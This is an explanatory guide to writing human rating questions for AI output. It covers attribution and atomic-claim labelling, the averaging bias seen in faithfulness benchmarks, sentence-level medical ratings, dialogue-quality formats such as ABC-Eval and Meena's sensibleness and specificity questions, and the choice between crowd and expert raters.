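The AIS instructions told raters to ignore whether the source was correct or trustworthy, and left that to a separate task. A response that repeats a source's mistake therefore counts as supported. Bohnet and colleagues see this as an advantage, because judging truth is difficult for all but the simplest questions. Ignoring source accuracy becomes a problem when a developer reports the share of supported answers as if it were the share of correct ones.

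A response can also be true without being fully attributable to the document. In one of the training examples, the response says the New York subway opened in "late 1904", but the document gives only the year. The correct label is "not fully attributable", even though the subway did open in October 1904.

Attribution also has little to do with whether a reply is good, so a chatbot trained on attribution labels alone would learn to recite its sources. In the Wikipedia-based chats, raters found that only about 16% of the replies written by people were attributable, because the writers had mixed in their own opinions and experiences, such as visits to Kentucky. Rashkin and colleagues say that strict attribution can conflict with what people want from casual chat.

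### How much to judge at once

AIS raters judged the whole response, and a single unsupported detail was enough to fail it. Rashkin and colleagues had a good reason for this with summaries, because two supported sentences can still mislead when put together, for instance by suggesting that events happened in the wrong order.

Failing a whole response for any error makes long responses look very bad. If a response contains ten claims, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, the whole response is right only about 60% of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). A developer could correctly describe this system as either 95% or 60% accurate. A failing label also doesn't show where the errors are or how many there are.

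An alternative is to split the response into atomic claims and label each one. Nenkova and Passonneau's Pyramid Method (2004) did something similar for summarisation, breaking summaries into small units of content to measure how much of the important material each one covered. FActScore (Min et al., 2023) applied the idea to the accuracy of text from language models, beginning with biographies. It breaks a response into atomic facts, checks each against a body of evidence, and divides the number of supported facts by the total. A biography with 40 facts, 32 of them supported, scores 0.8. The score measures precision, so omitting important facts does not lower it.

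The score depends on how someone splits the text into claims, because that changes the total. For example, "the subway opened in late 1904" scores zero against the document above if it is treated as one claim, but a half if it is split into "the subway opened in 1904" and "it opened late in the year".

Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, tried to get people and language models to split text into the same facts. They wrote guidelines covering pronouns, conditions and sentences joined by "and", and applied them to 13 German administrative documents. Two people each split three of the documents independently, and seven language models split a larger set. Software then paired facts that meant nearly the same thing and calculated how far the lists overlapped. Agreement between people, between models, and between people and models remained highly variable, even after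 the researchers revised the guidelines several times.

Most of the trouble was in deciding how finely to split text into claims. "The dog was brown and very tall" might contain two facts, or three for someone who separates "tall" from "very tall". Schmidt and colleagues describe a conflict between making claims short and making them independent. If a document says that residents who move must register within two weeks, "residents must register within two weeks" is short but omits the condition. Keeping the condition in every claim makes the claims longer and less atomic.

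Three documents and two people are too few to estimate how often human raters disagree, and official instructions contain more conditions than most chatbot answers. The study also measured how people split text, not whether they judged it the same way. Two raters could split a paragraph differently and still object to the same sentence. All raters should therefore receive the same list of claims. If each rater makes their own list, differences in splitting will look like disagreements about the facts.

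There is some evidence that splitting a claim into parts helps raters agree on the verdict. *FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) studied one-sentence claims about customer service calls, such as a claim that a customer chose an insurance plan because it covered a particular dentist. Two raters without guidance had a kappa of 0.28. Kappa rose to 0.58 with guidelines that told raters to break up the claim, check the concrete words first, and then check the interpretive words and how the parts relate. However, the first two raters had no shared instructions, so any decent guidelines might have helped.

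The headline agreement in *FECT* is 0.82, but Shin and colleagues reached it only after removing 84 ambiguous claims, about feelings or about how one thing related to another, and keeping 410. That is defensible for a test set, which needs clear answers. However, the 0.82 doesn't cover ambiguous claims, which also appear in the output of a product sold by Cresta, the company behind the study.

### Do raters apply the strict rule?

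Most datasets for checking summaries contain one human label per summary. Their users assume that "faithful" means the source supports every sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) argue in *Averaging Bias* that raters often pass a summary when the source supports most of it.

Each supported sentence scores 1 and each unsupported sentence scores 0. The strict rule takes the minimum of these scores, so a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence gets 0. An averaging rule takes the mean, which is 0.67 for that summary. If raters follow the strict rule, their labels should track the minimum more closely than the mean.

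None of the four benchmarks in the study had human labels for individual sentences, so Zhang and colleagues had five large language models (LLM judges) label the sentences. They then correlated the human label for each summary with the minimum and the mean of each judge's sentence labels. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would mean no relationship. Each cell gives the correlation for the minimum, then for the mean.

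| Judge | AggreFact-CNN | AggreFact-Other | DiverSumm | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.22 / 0.24 | 0.07 / 0.18 | 0.46 / 0.41 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.27 / 0.27 | 0.11 / 0.21 | 0.38 / 0.41 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.39 / 0.41 | 0.19 / 0.24 | 0.40 / 0.41 | 0.39 / 0.47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.25 / 0.23 | 0.14 / 0.17 | 0.33 / 0.28 | 0.31 / 0.40 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.20 / 0.21 | 0.15 / 0.18 | 0.15 / 0.29 | 0.14 / 0.26 |

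The mean does better for all five judges on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, and for three of the five on each of the other benchmarks. HaluEval has 20,000 summaries, so its margins of error are only about 0.01. The other benchmarks have between 563 and 1,017 summaries and margins of 0.06 to 0.10, which are larger than most of the differences. Zhang and colleagues reply that the difference can be small even when many of the labels come from averaging. In their simulation of AggreFact-CNN, the mean led by only 0.03 when an averaging rule produced 60% of the labels.

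Errors by the LLM judges could make strict human labels look like averages. If a judge wrongly flags one sentence in a sound three-sentence summary, the minimum drops from 1 to 0, while the mean drops only to 0.67. Zhang and colleagues calculated what share of sentences a judge could mislabel before this spoiled the test. The limit was 17.5% for AggreFact-CNN, 32.2% for AggreFact-Other, and 50% for the other two benchmarks. A person then labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries without seeing the judges' answers. Every judge's error rate was below the limit, although the worst, 28.6% for Llama on AggreFact-Other, is high enough to leave some doubt.

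They also looked for the errors directly, by picking out summaries that humans had labelled faithful but in which all five judges had flagged a sentence. These made up 2% of the summaries labelled faithful in AggreFact-CNN, 40% in AggreFact-Other, 7% in DiverSumm and 14% in HaluEval. A person reread the flagged sentences in up to 25 of these summaries per benchmark (the paper's limitations section gives 20) and confirmed that 61 of 78 were unsupported: 10 of 13 in AggreFact-CNN, 22 of 28 in AggreFact-Other, 5 of 10 in DiverSumm and 24 of 27 in HaluEval.

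This check is the most convincing part of the study because it doesn't depend on the correlations. Summaries that passed as faithful do contain unsupported sentences. It is less certain whether raters average, particularly on HaluEval, where the correlations look cleanest. HaluEval built its summary set by pairing newspaper highlights, which it counted as faithful, with versions that ChatGPT had altered to include errors. Those labels reflect how each item was made more than what a rater thought of it. The AIS raters judged only 54% of the understandable highlights from the same news collection to be attributable to their articles. Some of the confirmed errors in HaluEval are website navigation that got into the text.

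The pattern could also arise if raters know the strict rule but miss some unsupported sentences. If they overlook any given one half the time, they will pass a summary with one bad sentence half the time, and a summary with three bad sentences one time in eight. Their labels would then follow the share of good sentences, much like an average, even if no rater was averaging. The two explanations call for different instructions, since a clearer statement of the rule would help lenient raters but not inattentive ones.

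Asking about each sentence separately and calculating the whole response's label from the answers would help in both cases. But errors can go unnoticed within a sentence too. On two other datasets that did have human labels for sentences, Zhang and colleagues split the sentences into smaller claims and found the same pattern for every judge.

### What doctors gained from judging sentence by sentence

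Smaller units take more time, and they don't suit every question. *CQA-EVAL* (Bologna, Pan et al., 2025) tested this with 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app. Each question had one answer from a physician, one from GPT-4 and one from Llama 3.1. Six physicians rated whether the 300 answers were correct, were relevant to the question, and told the patient about risks. Each answer had three raters, who rated it twice at different points in the study, once as a whole and once by judging up to six of its sentences one at a time in the context of the full answer.

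Agreement on correctness was 0.74 when raters judged whole answers and 0.90 when they judged sentences. It was still 0.88 when the researchers combined the sentence labels into one verdict per answer, counting an answer as incorrect if any sentence was. Agreement on relevance was higher for whole answers (0.71) than for sentences (about 0.3). A background sentence may look irrelevant alone but be necessary to the answer. Agreement on risks was poor either way, between 0.24 and 0.43, probably because raters had to notice missing warnings.

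The study measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement by the number of labels, regardless of how often raters use each one. When nearly every sentence is correct, as here, raters can easily agree and get a high kappa. The correctness scores were more lopsided for sentences than for whole answers, which probably explains some of the improvement. The study can't show whether the physicians caught more errors.

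Labeling individual sentences changed which answers scored best. When physicians rated whole answers for correctness, those written by other physicians scored 0.78, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4 and 0.93 for Llama. When they rated each sentence, the physicians' answers scored 0.99, GPT-4's 0.98 and Llama's 0.93. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters of whole answers had given the models credit for writing more. If they are right, the single question about overall accuracy was partly measuring style.

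Labelling up to six sentences took 460 seconds per answer, compared with 239 for labelling the answer as a whole. Labelling only three of the six took roughly half as long, and the results still correlated above 0.8 with those from all six. This shortcut works well for comparing systems but poorly for approving individual answers, because if one sentence in six is wrong, a random sample of three will leave it out half the time.

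The exact figures may not carry over to other fields, since the study used six physicians and fairly ordinary medical questions. The physicians also judged the answers from their medical knowledge, without a source to consult. Still, the split between correctness and relevance makes sense, because a rater can usually check a fact in isolation but has to read the whole answer to see whether it addresses the question.

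### Which labels to offer

AIS has two labels, "yes" and "no". They are easy to use, but "no" covers a source that contradicts the claim, a source about something else, and a source that supports all but one word of the claim. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) lists eight earlier datasets. Four have only those two labels, two add "partially supportive", and two separate contradiction from irrelevance.

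Hu and colleagues use four labels. A source is supportive if it contains everything needed for the answer, and partially supportive if some of that is missing. In their example of partial support, the answer is that Heath Ledger played Patrick in *10 Things I Hate About You*, but the source lists Ledger in the cast without naming his role. A contradictory source leads to a different answer, and an irrelevant one contains nothing that helps.

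Three of the researchers labelled two samples themselves. Their overall agreement was good, with Fleiss's kappa at 0.78 and 0.75, but it varied by label. They agreed most often on "supportive", then on "irrelevant", and less often on "partially supportive" and "contradictory", though the paper gives no figures for each label. They often confused "partially supportive" with "irrelevant", and Hu and colleagues say that raters without the necessary background looked for shared keywords instead. Crowd workers will probably have more trouble than the researchers, who invented the labels.

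Their example of contradiction shows how easily it happens. The answer is that George Pal directed a production called *Puppetoons*, and the source names Arnold Leibovit as the director of the 1987 film *The Puppetoon Movie*. That film is a compilation of Pal's much earlier shorts, so the source is about a different work and doesn't contradict the answer. A rater would have to know some animation history to see this.

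Splitting an answer into claims removes most of the need for a "partially supportive" label. The cast list supports the claim that Ledger was in the film but not the claim that he played Patrick. Each claim gets a simple label, and the response is partly supported if some of its claims are supported and others aren't. If answers aren't split, dropping the "partially supportive" label would lose a lot of information. Hu and colleagues examined 234 answers from a system that cites its sources and found that 44% were fully supported and 25% were partially supported, which made partial support the most common fault.

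Raters also need a way to say that they can't judge an item. The AIS task let them flag one if, for example, its source was a table of chemical reactions that only a specialist could follow. The results have to include these flags. Bohnet and colleagues criticise an evaluation of GopherCite, a DeepMind system that quotes evidence for its answers, because it kept only 115 of its 307 questions after raters had skipped items. The system scored 80% on those 115, but that score is hard to interpret without knowing why raters skipped the others.

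None of the datasets that Hu and colleagues list has a "disputed" label. Such a label has little use when raters are given a single source. If the source describes a disagreement and the response states one side as fact, the response has left out important context, which already makes it unsupported under AIS. "Disputed" becomes useful when raters search the web and find good sources on both sides. The instructions should then ask for a link to a source on each side, because otherwise raters will choose "disputed" when they are just unsure.

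### A sample question

In an example from Rashkin and colleagues, a two-sentence response answers the question about Harrison's age when *Wonderwall Music* came out. The first sentence gives his age as 25, and the second reads, "It was the first solo album by a member of the Beatles." The source, the Wikipedia paragraph quoted earlier, also calls the album his solo debut. One person has already split the response into claims and replaced the pronouns, so every rater will see the same list.

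**Before the source appears.** Read the response and the conversation before it. Can you tell what every part of it means? (Yes / No, and which part is unclear)

When annotators have the source, they should put "According to this passage" in front of each claim and judge whether the result is accurate. They should use only the passage and simple arithmetic, regardless of whether they think the passage is right.

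- *Supported:* the passage states the claim, or it follows directly from the passage.
- *Contradicted:* the claim and the passage can't both be true. Copy the words that conflict.
- *Not in the passage:* the passage doesn't settle the claim either way, even if you know it to be true.
- *Cannot judge:* the passage is damaged, unclear or too technical for you. Explain which.

**Last question.** Taken as a whole, does the response give an impression that the passage doesn't support? (Yes / No, and what it is)

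| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. | Supported | Born February 1943, album released November 1968. |
| *Wonderwall Music* was the first solo album by a member of the Beatles. | Not in the passage | The passage calls it Harrison's own debut and has nothing on the other members' albums. |

The developer calculates the overall label from the table, so the rater never gives one. Only half the claims have support, so the response fails under the strict rule.

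## Writing the question for dialogue quality

Raters can check factual grounding against a passage, but they have nothing similar for dialogue quality. So the question's writer has to decide how much of the conversation raters judge at once, whether they see one response or two, and whether they give an overall opinion or look for something specific.

### Two yes/no questions

In the simplest format, the rater reads one response, along with the conversation before it, and answers a yes/no question. Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, used two such questions, about sensibleness and specificity, to score Google's Meena chatbot. Google later used the same questions for LaMDA. When one speaker says "I love tennis", the reply "That's nice" makes sense but isn't specific, because it would fit many other conversations. "Me too, I can't get enough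 of Roger Federer!" is both sensible and specific. A chatbot's overall score was the average of the percentage of its responses rated sensible and the percentage rated specific.

Adiwardana and colleagues had five crowd raters label each response to 1,477 fixed conversation openings. Across the tests of Meena models, raters agreed 76% of the time on whether a response made sense (alpha 0.42) and 66% of the time on whether it was specific (alpha 0.30). Agreement was higher for responses by XiaoIce, a Mandarin-speaking chatbot, at 77% for sense (alpha 0.54) and 81% for specificity (alpha 0.40). The rise from 66% to 81% overstates the improvement, because only 17% of XiaoIce's responses counted as specific, and raters who mostly answer "no" will often agree by chance. The paper calls the XiaoIce agreement "fairly strong", which is generous for an alpha of 0.40.

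The Meena researchers settled on two questions after several pilots, in which extra questions added no information and more subjective ones lowered agreement among raters. Choosing questions this way can leave out things users value. The volunteers who chatted with XiaoIce reported that it showed empathy and personality, but neither question measures those traits, and XiaoIce scored 31% overall to Meena's 79%.

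### Marking named behaviours

Raters can also check for specific chatbot behaviours. *Don't Forget Your ABC's* (Finch, Finch and Choi, 2022) compared one such format, ABC-Eval, with three common ones. Undergraduates held 400 conversations, averaging 30 turns, with four chatbots of the time. Professional raters who had not taken part in the conversations then labelled them in all four formats.

| Format | What the rater does | What comes out | Median time |
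|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation rating | Scores a whole conversation from 1 to 5 on eight qualities | Eight scores per conversation | 2.8 minutes |
| Turn rating | Scores every chatbot response from 1 to 5 on the same qualities | Eight scores per response | 19.9 minutes |
| Comparison | Reads two conversations side by side and picks the better one on each quality | Eight choices per pair | 4.4 minutes per pair |
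| ABC-Eval | Marks which of 16 behaviours each response shows | The share of responses with each behaviour | 25.6 minutes |

The eight qualities were consistency, emotional understanding, engagingness, grammar, informativeness, proactivity, relevance and overall quality. At $20 an hour, labelling all 400 conversations once would cost about $290 with comparisons, $370 with conversation ratings, $2,660 with turn ratings and $3,410 with ABC-Eval. Finch and colleagues later dropped some of the behaviours from ABC-Eval, which cut its cost to about $2,020.

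Ten of the 16 behaviours are faults. A response can be hard to interpret, antisocial, unempathetic, irrelevant or repetitive. It can also ignore the user, defy common sense, get a fact wrong, contradict something the chatbot said earlier, or contradict something the user said earlier. The other six are showing empathy, using a fact correctly, following up on the last turn, changing the subject, sharing the chatbot's supposed preferences, and sharing its supposed life experiences.

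Each definition came with borderline cases. If a user says that pizza is the best food, the chatbot's answer "You're crazy" is not antisocial because it expresses disagreement, but "Your friend sounds annoying" counts as antisocial. Raters who were still unsure had to judge whether most people would find the response shockingly inappropriate, so the format narrows the question but still leaves room for opinion.

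The number of behaviours per task also mattered. In the first pilot, raters tracked four to nine behaviours at once, and alpha was 0.18. After Finch and colleagues split the work into tasks with one to four behaviours each, alpha rose to 0.49. Part of that gain came from using more graduate students, but among graduate students alone, alpha still rose from 0.39 to 0.50.

In the main study, a second rater relabelled 100 of the conversations. Raters agreed more on most of the behaviours than on most of the ratings and comparisons. Agreement was generally no higher for comparisons than for ratings, except that raters agreed more on which of two conversations was better overall than on an overall score for one. The paper plots the alphas, which measure agreement, in a chart without listing their values. The alphas for antisocial and uninterpretable responses have wide margins of error because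 there were few examples.

Finch and colleagues also tested whether each label predicted the overall rating the student in the conversation gave, because annotators can agree on behaviours that don't matter to anyone. Labels for empathy, relevance and consistency predicted it best, and within those groups the behaviours mostly predicted it better than the matching ratings did. Violations of common sense were also among the strongest predictors. Comparisons were the weakest format. When all the labels from one format were combined in a single model, the behaviours explained more of the variation in the students' ratings than any other format did. Most of the important behaviours added predictive information that the others didn't, while the eight conversation ratings overlapped much more.

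Factual errors and the correct use of facts were both poor predictors, yet factual errors were the best label for telling the chatbots apart. With 32 conversations per chatbot, the rate of factual errors differed significantly (at the 5% level) in all six pairings of the four chatbots, while the overall conversation rating differed significantly in only one. A developer who relied on users' overall ratings could therefore miss a large difference in accuracy, and preference labels have the same weakness.

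The case for naming behaviours over rating each turn is less clear. At the 5% level, a behaviour label separated 3.3 of the six pairs on average and a turn rating 3.25, while a conversation rating separated 2.25 and a comparison 0.75. Much of the advantage of the first two methods on this test may come from judging every response, whatever the question. The figure for behaviours may also be too high, because the test of proportions used to calculate it appears to treat responses from the same conversation as independent.

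### One response or two

Developers often collect preference labels on pairs of responses because they expect people to find comparing easier than scoring. *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025) tested this by having the same people label the same data both ways.

Thirty-three graduate students labelled 720 items, two students per item, from a dataset released by the AI company Anthropic. Each item had a conversation and two possible responses. Half the items came from the dataset's "helpful" part and half from its "harmless" part. In one task, the students scored single responses from 1 to 5 for quality. In the other, they saw both responses and chose one or neither. If they chose one, they said whether it was a little or much better. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

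Weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.48 for single responses and 0.43 for pairs. Those figures come from different scales, so a fairer test is to infer each rater's preference from their two single scores. Kappa was 0.38 for these inferred preferences and 0.40 for those that raters stated directly. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that labels on pairs were better.

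The formats weren't interchangeable, though. A rater's single scores implied the choice they made in the paired task only 60% of the time, and two raters looking at the same pair made the same choice 59% of the time. Corrected for chance, raters were more consistent with themselves than with each other (0.50 versus 0.40). The items that caused serious disagreement in one format were mostly not the ones that caused it in the other, and pooling the two sets of labels did not raise agreement. An item that two raters dispute may therefore be clear in a different format.

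This result comes from one dataset and one class of students, with two labels per item and no definition of quality. A comparison on a named quality might give a different result. Still, this one weakens the usual reason for preferring pairs, and single scores have the practical advantage of showing when both responses are bad.

### How a ranking can be firm when raters disagree

*An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems* (Lee, Lim and Sedoc, 2020) compared ten chatbots by showing crowd raters a prompt and two possible next responses. Raters picked the better response or called it a tie. Usually three raters judged each of 200 prompts, for 600 judgments per pair of systems, and the whole study cost about $1,300. Agreement between raters, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was between 0.1 and 0.5, which most researchers would call poor to moderate. Even so, Blender and DialoGPT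 were generally better than the other systems by a statistically significant margin.

Suppose, for example, that on every prompt, 60% of people would prefer system X's response to system Y's. Two people drawn at random will make the same choice 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), which is the agreement expected by chance at that rate, so kappa is zero. But over 600 independent judgments, X wins about 60% with a standard error of two percentage points, which puts it five standard errors above a tie. Raters who judge the same prompt aren't fully independent, but even if their answers on a prompt correlated at 0.3, the standard error would be about 2.5 points and X would still be clearly ahead.

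Kappa measures whether raters agree on which model did better on each prompt. Ranking the models requires only the average of their judgments, in which random disagreements cancel out. Google's scores for Meena were stable for the same reason. Individual raters agreed rather weakly, but when Google scored one version seven times, with new responses each time, the combined score had a standard deviation of only two points.

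Lee and colleagues turned wins into a ranking with methods such as the Bradley–Terry model. This model gives each system a strength and uses a formula to calculate the chance that one system beats another. DeepMind used the same formula for preferences between Sparrow's responses.

Training requires more of the labels, because a reward model has to learn which response is better for a particular prompt. In the example, 40% of single labels favour the response that most people would reject, and taking the majority of three raters helps only a little. With enough data, a reward model can average out some of this noise and learn that responses like X's usually win. But when kappa is near zero, the labels contain almost no information about when a response like Y's would be better, so the model can't learn those exceptions.

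Careless raters can also change a ranking when the gap between systems is small. On one set of prompts, raters preferred an older system called ConvAI2 to Blender by two percentage points. Lee and colleagues read the answers and found 54 in which the rater had chosen the clearly worse response. All 54 came from seven people, whose labels correlated negatively with everyone else's. Lee and colleagues suspected guessing and rejected the result, though they noted that a few of the roughly one thousand raters could look like this by chance.

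### Which qualities raters agree on

*Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (Joko, 2026) describes CRSArena-Eval, a set of labels on 467 conversations between people and nine systems that recommend things such as films. The conversations come from *CRS Arena* (2024), a website where users tried two systems one after the other and chose between them. Three crowd raters answered two questions about every response and five about the whole conversation, and additional raters broke ties. Raters spent about two minutes on each conversation and earned £0.30 for it.

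| Question | Judged on | Alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Does the response make sense and suit the user's interests? | Response | 0.61 |
| What is your overall impression? | Conversation | 0.57 |
| Does the system understand the request and try to meet it? | Conversation | 0.50 |
| Does the user end up accepting a suggestion? | Conversation | 0.48 |
| Does the response make the user want to carry on? | Response | 0.38 |
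| Does a suitable suggestion come within three exchanges? | Conversation | 0.29 |
| Does the system try to interest the user in something new? | Conversation | 0.23 |

Both questions about interest did badly, as one might expect. The poor result for the question about three exchanges is more surprising, because that question has a clear limit and only two possible answers. But raters have to guess which films would have suited a stranger, and even a precise question won't produce agreement if the answer isn't in the transcript. The vaguest question, about overall impression, came second.

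These alphas are mostly higher than those for an older dataset that used the same seven questions and had an alpha of only 0.32 for overall impression. Joko attributes the difference to better labelling, and the raters did have to pass a quiz and hidden tests. But the older conversations were between two people, so they probably varied less in quality than the output of nine chatbots, and alpha tends to be lower when the items are similar.

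In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had about five crowd raters score each of 200 film conversations from that older source on 18 qualities. They then estimated the reliability of the scores, meaning the share of their variation that came from real differences between conversations. For a single rater, reliability was 0.30 for satisfaction, 0.15 for rapport and 0.12 for how human the recommender seemed. Averaging five raters raised these figures to 0.69, 0.47 and 0.41.

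The standard formula for averages shows how many raters each question needs. If one rater's reliability is *r*, the average of *k* raters has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). To reach 0.75, which Müller and colleagues treat as the threshold for "good", a developer would need about seven raters for satisfaction and 22 for humanness. (The paper also reports a simpler statistic that is exactly zero for 17 of the 18 qualities, and blames raters who were stricter than others. But differences in strictness should lower both statistics about equally, so a fault in the calculation seems more likely.)

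Many of the 18 questions measured nearly the same thing. Conversations with high satisfaction scores also scored high on trust and on willingness to use the system or buy what it recommended. Accuracy scores were similarly correlated with ease of use. Müller and colleagues call this a halo effect, in which a general impression influences every answer. This is plausible, but a recommender who understands the request may really be both more accurate and easier to deal with. Rapport and humanness were less correlated with the other questions, but this doesn't prove that raters saw them as distinct, because noisy scores correlate weakly with everything.

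### The person in the conversation or a later reader

Müller's raters had to imagine themselves as the person looking for a film. The study had no ratings from the original participants, who would have known whether a suggestion appealed to them, so it can't show whether the raters guessed correctly. Participants are better judges of their own experience, such as their satisfaction or trust.

Using participants as raters also has drawbacks. Each conversation has only one, so researchers can't measure agreement between raters. Participants also have to chat and judge at the same time, which Deriu, Tuggener and colleagues (2020) argue in *Spot The Bot* is mentally demanding and produces poor conversations. They cite a chatbot competition whose organisers discarded half of the conversations between people and chatbots for low quality. Adiwardana and colleagues remark that people sometimes say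 strange things to a chatbot to find out what it can't handle.

Someone who reads a conversation afterwards can judge whether a response contradicts an earlier one at least as well as a participant can, and several readers can label the same transcript. ABC-Eval gives each group the task it does best. Readers mark behaviours, and the participants' own ratings show which behaviours matter.

Developers should at least avoid comparing scores given by chat participants with scores given by outside readers. The people chatting with Meena gave it 79%, while the human benchmark of 86% came from transcripts labelled by majority vote of five outside readers. The change of judge could explain some of the seven-point gap.

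### What changes over many turns

Some faults appear only across several responses. Finch and colleagues tried out CEM, a chatbot designed to give empathetic replies, which they had trained using its developers' published code. It told one user that it wished him luck, that he would be fine, and that it was happy for him. When he asked what it did for work, it told him that he would do great. Most of these replies would seem kind to a rater who saw them alone, but the people who had whole conversations with CEM gave it 1.1 out of 5.

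Small error rates also add up over a conversation, as they do over the claims in a long answer. In the main ABC-Eval study, contradictions and needless repetition appeared in about 5% of responses. If these faults occurred at random, more than half of the conversations would contain at least one, since each had about 15 chatbot responses.

Deriu and colleagues measured the effect of length directly. They had chatbots talk to each other, mixed in conversations between people, and cut each conversation off after, for example, two, three or five exchanges. Different raters saw each length and marked every speaker as human, chatbot or unsure. If raters spot a chatbot after five exchanges, it became recognizable at some point in those five; otherwise, it passed for at least that long. Statistical methods developed for medical trials can use many such judgments to estimate how long each chatbot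 passes as human. Passing as human is a doubtful goal for an assistant that people know to be a machine, but the same design would work for other questions, such as when a user would lose patience.

### Behaviours or one overall judgment

Developers can use a list of behaviours to see what to fix. The list also reveals factual errors that users overlook, and raters agree more on most of its items than on ratings. But using it takes several times as long as rating a conversation, and it covers only the faults its designers thought of. Finch and colleagues based theirs on the weaknesses of chatbots from about 2021, and it has no entry for flattery or for padding an answer with detail. Someone also has to decide how to weigh a contradiction against a show of empathy.

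An overall judgment leaves that weighing to the rater and can register a fault nobody has named yet. It's quick, and in both recommender studies it was among the questions raters answered most consistently. Müller and colleagues therefore recommend a few broad questions over 18 narrow ones. But two raters can give the same score for unrelated reasons, and the developer learns that a conversation went badly without learning why.

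Finch and colleagues recommend collecting a rating of the whole conversation along with labels for the behaviours that bear on the developer's goals. That seems right for testing, because if the overall rating falls while every labelled behaviour stays level, the list of behaviours is missing something. For training, separate behaviour labels also let the developer set the weight of factual errors, instead of accepting the low weight that users seem to give them.

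### Rewriting a vague question

Consider the question "How interesting was the reply, from 1 to 5?" Raters will differ over what interests them and over what separates a 3 from a 4. A stricter version replaces it with two yes/no questions:

1. Does the reply name or ask about something in the user's last message? A word like "that" or "it" is not enough.
2. Does the reply contain a fact, question or suggestion that has not come up before?

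A reply counts as interesting if both answers are "yes". In the invented examples below, the user has just written, "I finally played my cello for my grandmother last night."

| Reply | Question 1 | Question 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That's nice." | No | No | Not interesting |
| "What did you play for your grandmother?" | Yes | Yes | Interesting |
| "A cello has four strings." | Yes | Yes | Interesting |
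| "Oh, I wish I could have heard it!" | No | No | Not interesting |

Two raters would probably agree on every row, but most people would call the last two results wrong. The fact about strings is dull and ignores the occasion, while many users would like the warm reply. The new questions measure whether a reply responds to the subject and adds to it, which is only part of being interesting. A chatbot trained on these labels would probably learn to end every reply with a question.

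## Choosing, training and checking raters

Even a carefully written question produces poor labels if raters skim the response or don't know enough to judge it. Developers can recruit crowd raters online, train a smaller group, or hire experts in the subject, with each option usually costing more than the one before. In the studies below, an "expert" can be a communications professor, a medical student, someone with a master's degree in any subject, or one of the researchers.

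### Errors that needed no expertise

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, tested whether raters notice planted errors. They chose 40 questions that need no specialist knowledge, such as how to deal with stress, and had GPT-4 write twelve answers to each. Some answers were correct, some had factual errors, and some had spelling or grammar mistakes. Each kind came in a long version of about 100 words and a short one of about 50. Wu and Aji then edited any answers that lacked the requested errors. The minor factual errors were mostly invented names and wrong numbers. The major ones were obvious. For example, one answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

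Crowd raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online jobs, compared the answers in pairs. All 377 had completed over 5,000 jobs with a success rate of at least 99%. Twenty people with a master's degree or higher from an English-speaking country, whom the paper calls experts, judged 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

Wu and Aji converted the choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Every version starts at 1,000. A version rated *d* points above another is expected to win a share of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their comparisons, with a tie counting as half a win. The table gives the ratings for overall quality.

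| Answer | Crowd | Graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 1091 | 1162 |
| Long, several major errors | 1025 | 892 |
| Short, correct | 970 | 1029 |
| Short, several major errors | 937 | 832 |

The crowd preferred a long answer full of major errors to a short correct one. They may have valued detail more than accuracy, so Wu and Aji also asked about accuracy separately. On accuracy alone, the crowd's judgments gave short correct answers an Elo rating of 963 and short answers with several major errors 955, which means the correct answer should win about 51% of the time. The graduates' judgments gave ratings of 1040 and 787, which means it should win about 81% of the time.

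The graduates probably did better because they took more care, since a master's degree wouldn't have taught them that Floga is nonsense. They spent about two minutes on each comparison. Crowd workers could answer after 20 seconds, but most people need closer to 50 seconds to read two 100-word answers. Careless answers also pull every rating towards 1,000, and the crowd's ratings roughly fit that pattern.

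The paper's section heading "Stop Using Crowd-Sourced Annotators!" goes further than the result allows. Each comparison seems to have had only one crowd rater, and the paper mentions no hidden test questions. The graduates' ratings are also rough, since some versions appeared in as few as 28 of their comparisons.

### A crowd that matched the experts

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used the same marketplace for *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* and got a very different result. Their crowd raters read a conversation and chose the better of two possible next responses, or called it a tie. On 200 comparisons, the crowd's answer matched the experts' 86% of the time, and the two groups picked opposite winners 6.5% of the time. Kappa, calculated from the paper's counts, was about 0.79, compared with 0.08 between crowd and graduates in Wu and Aji's study.

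Several things could explain the gap. Pang and colleagues used the majority vote of five raters. If five raters each match the expert 70% of the time on a two-way choice, independently of one another, their majority matches 84% of the time. One question in ten was a hidden test with an obvious answer, and the researchers discarded all labels from raters who failed too many. Raters earned an average of $23 an hour. The experts were the researchers themselves, who had presumably agreed on what a good response was before they instructed the raters.

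The task was also easier. Raters looked for a response that was "sensible, engaging, and friendly", which takes no research, and they needed only 25 seconds on average. Nobody varied these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

### Empathy, where the experts differ

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) examined 200 conversations in which one person described a problem and another offered support. The conversations came from four datasets, which had 21 questions in total, such as whether the supporter gave unsolicited advice. Three communication specialists from the research team and three language models answered the questions. The study also used crowd labels, most of which came from earlier studies.

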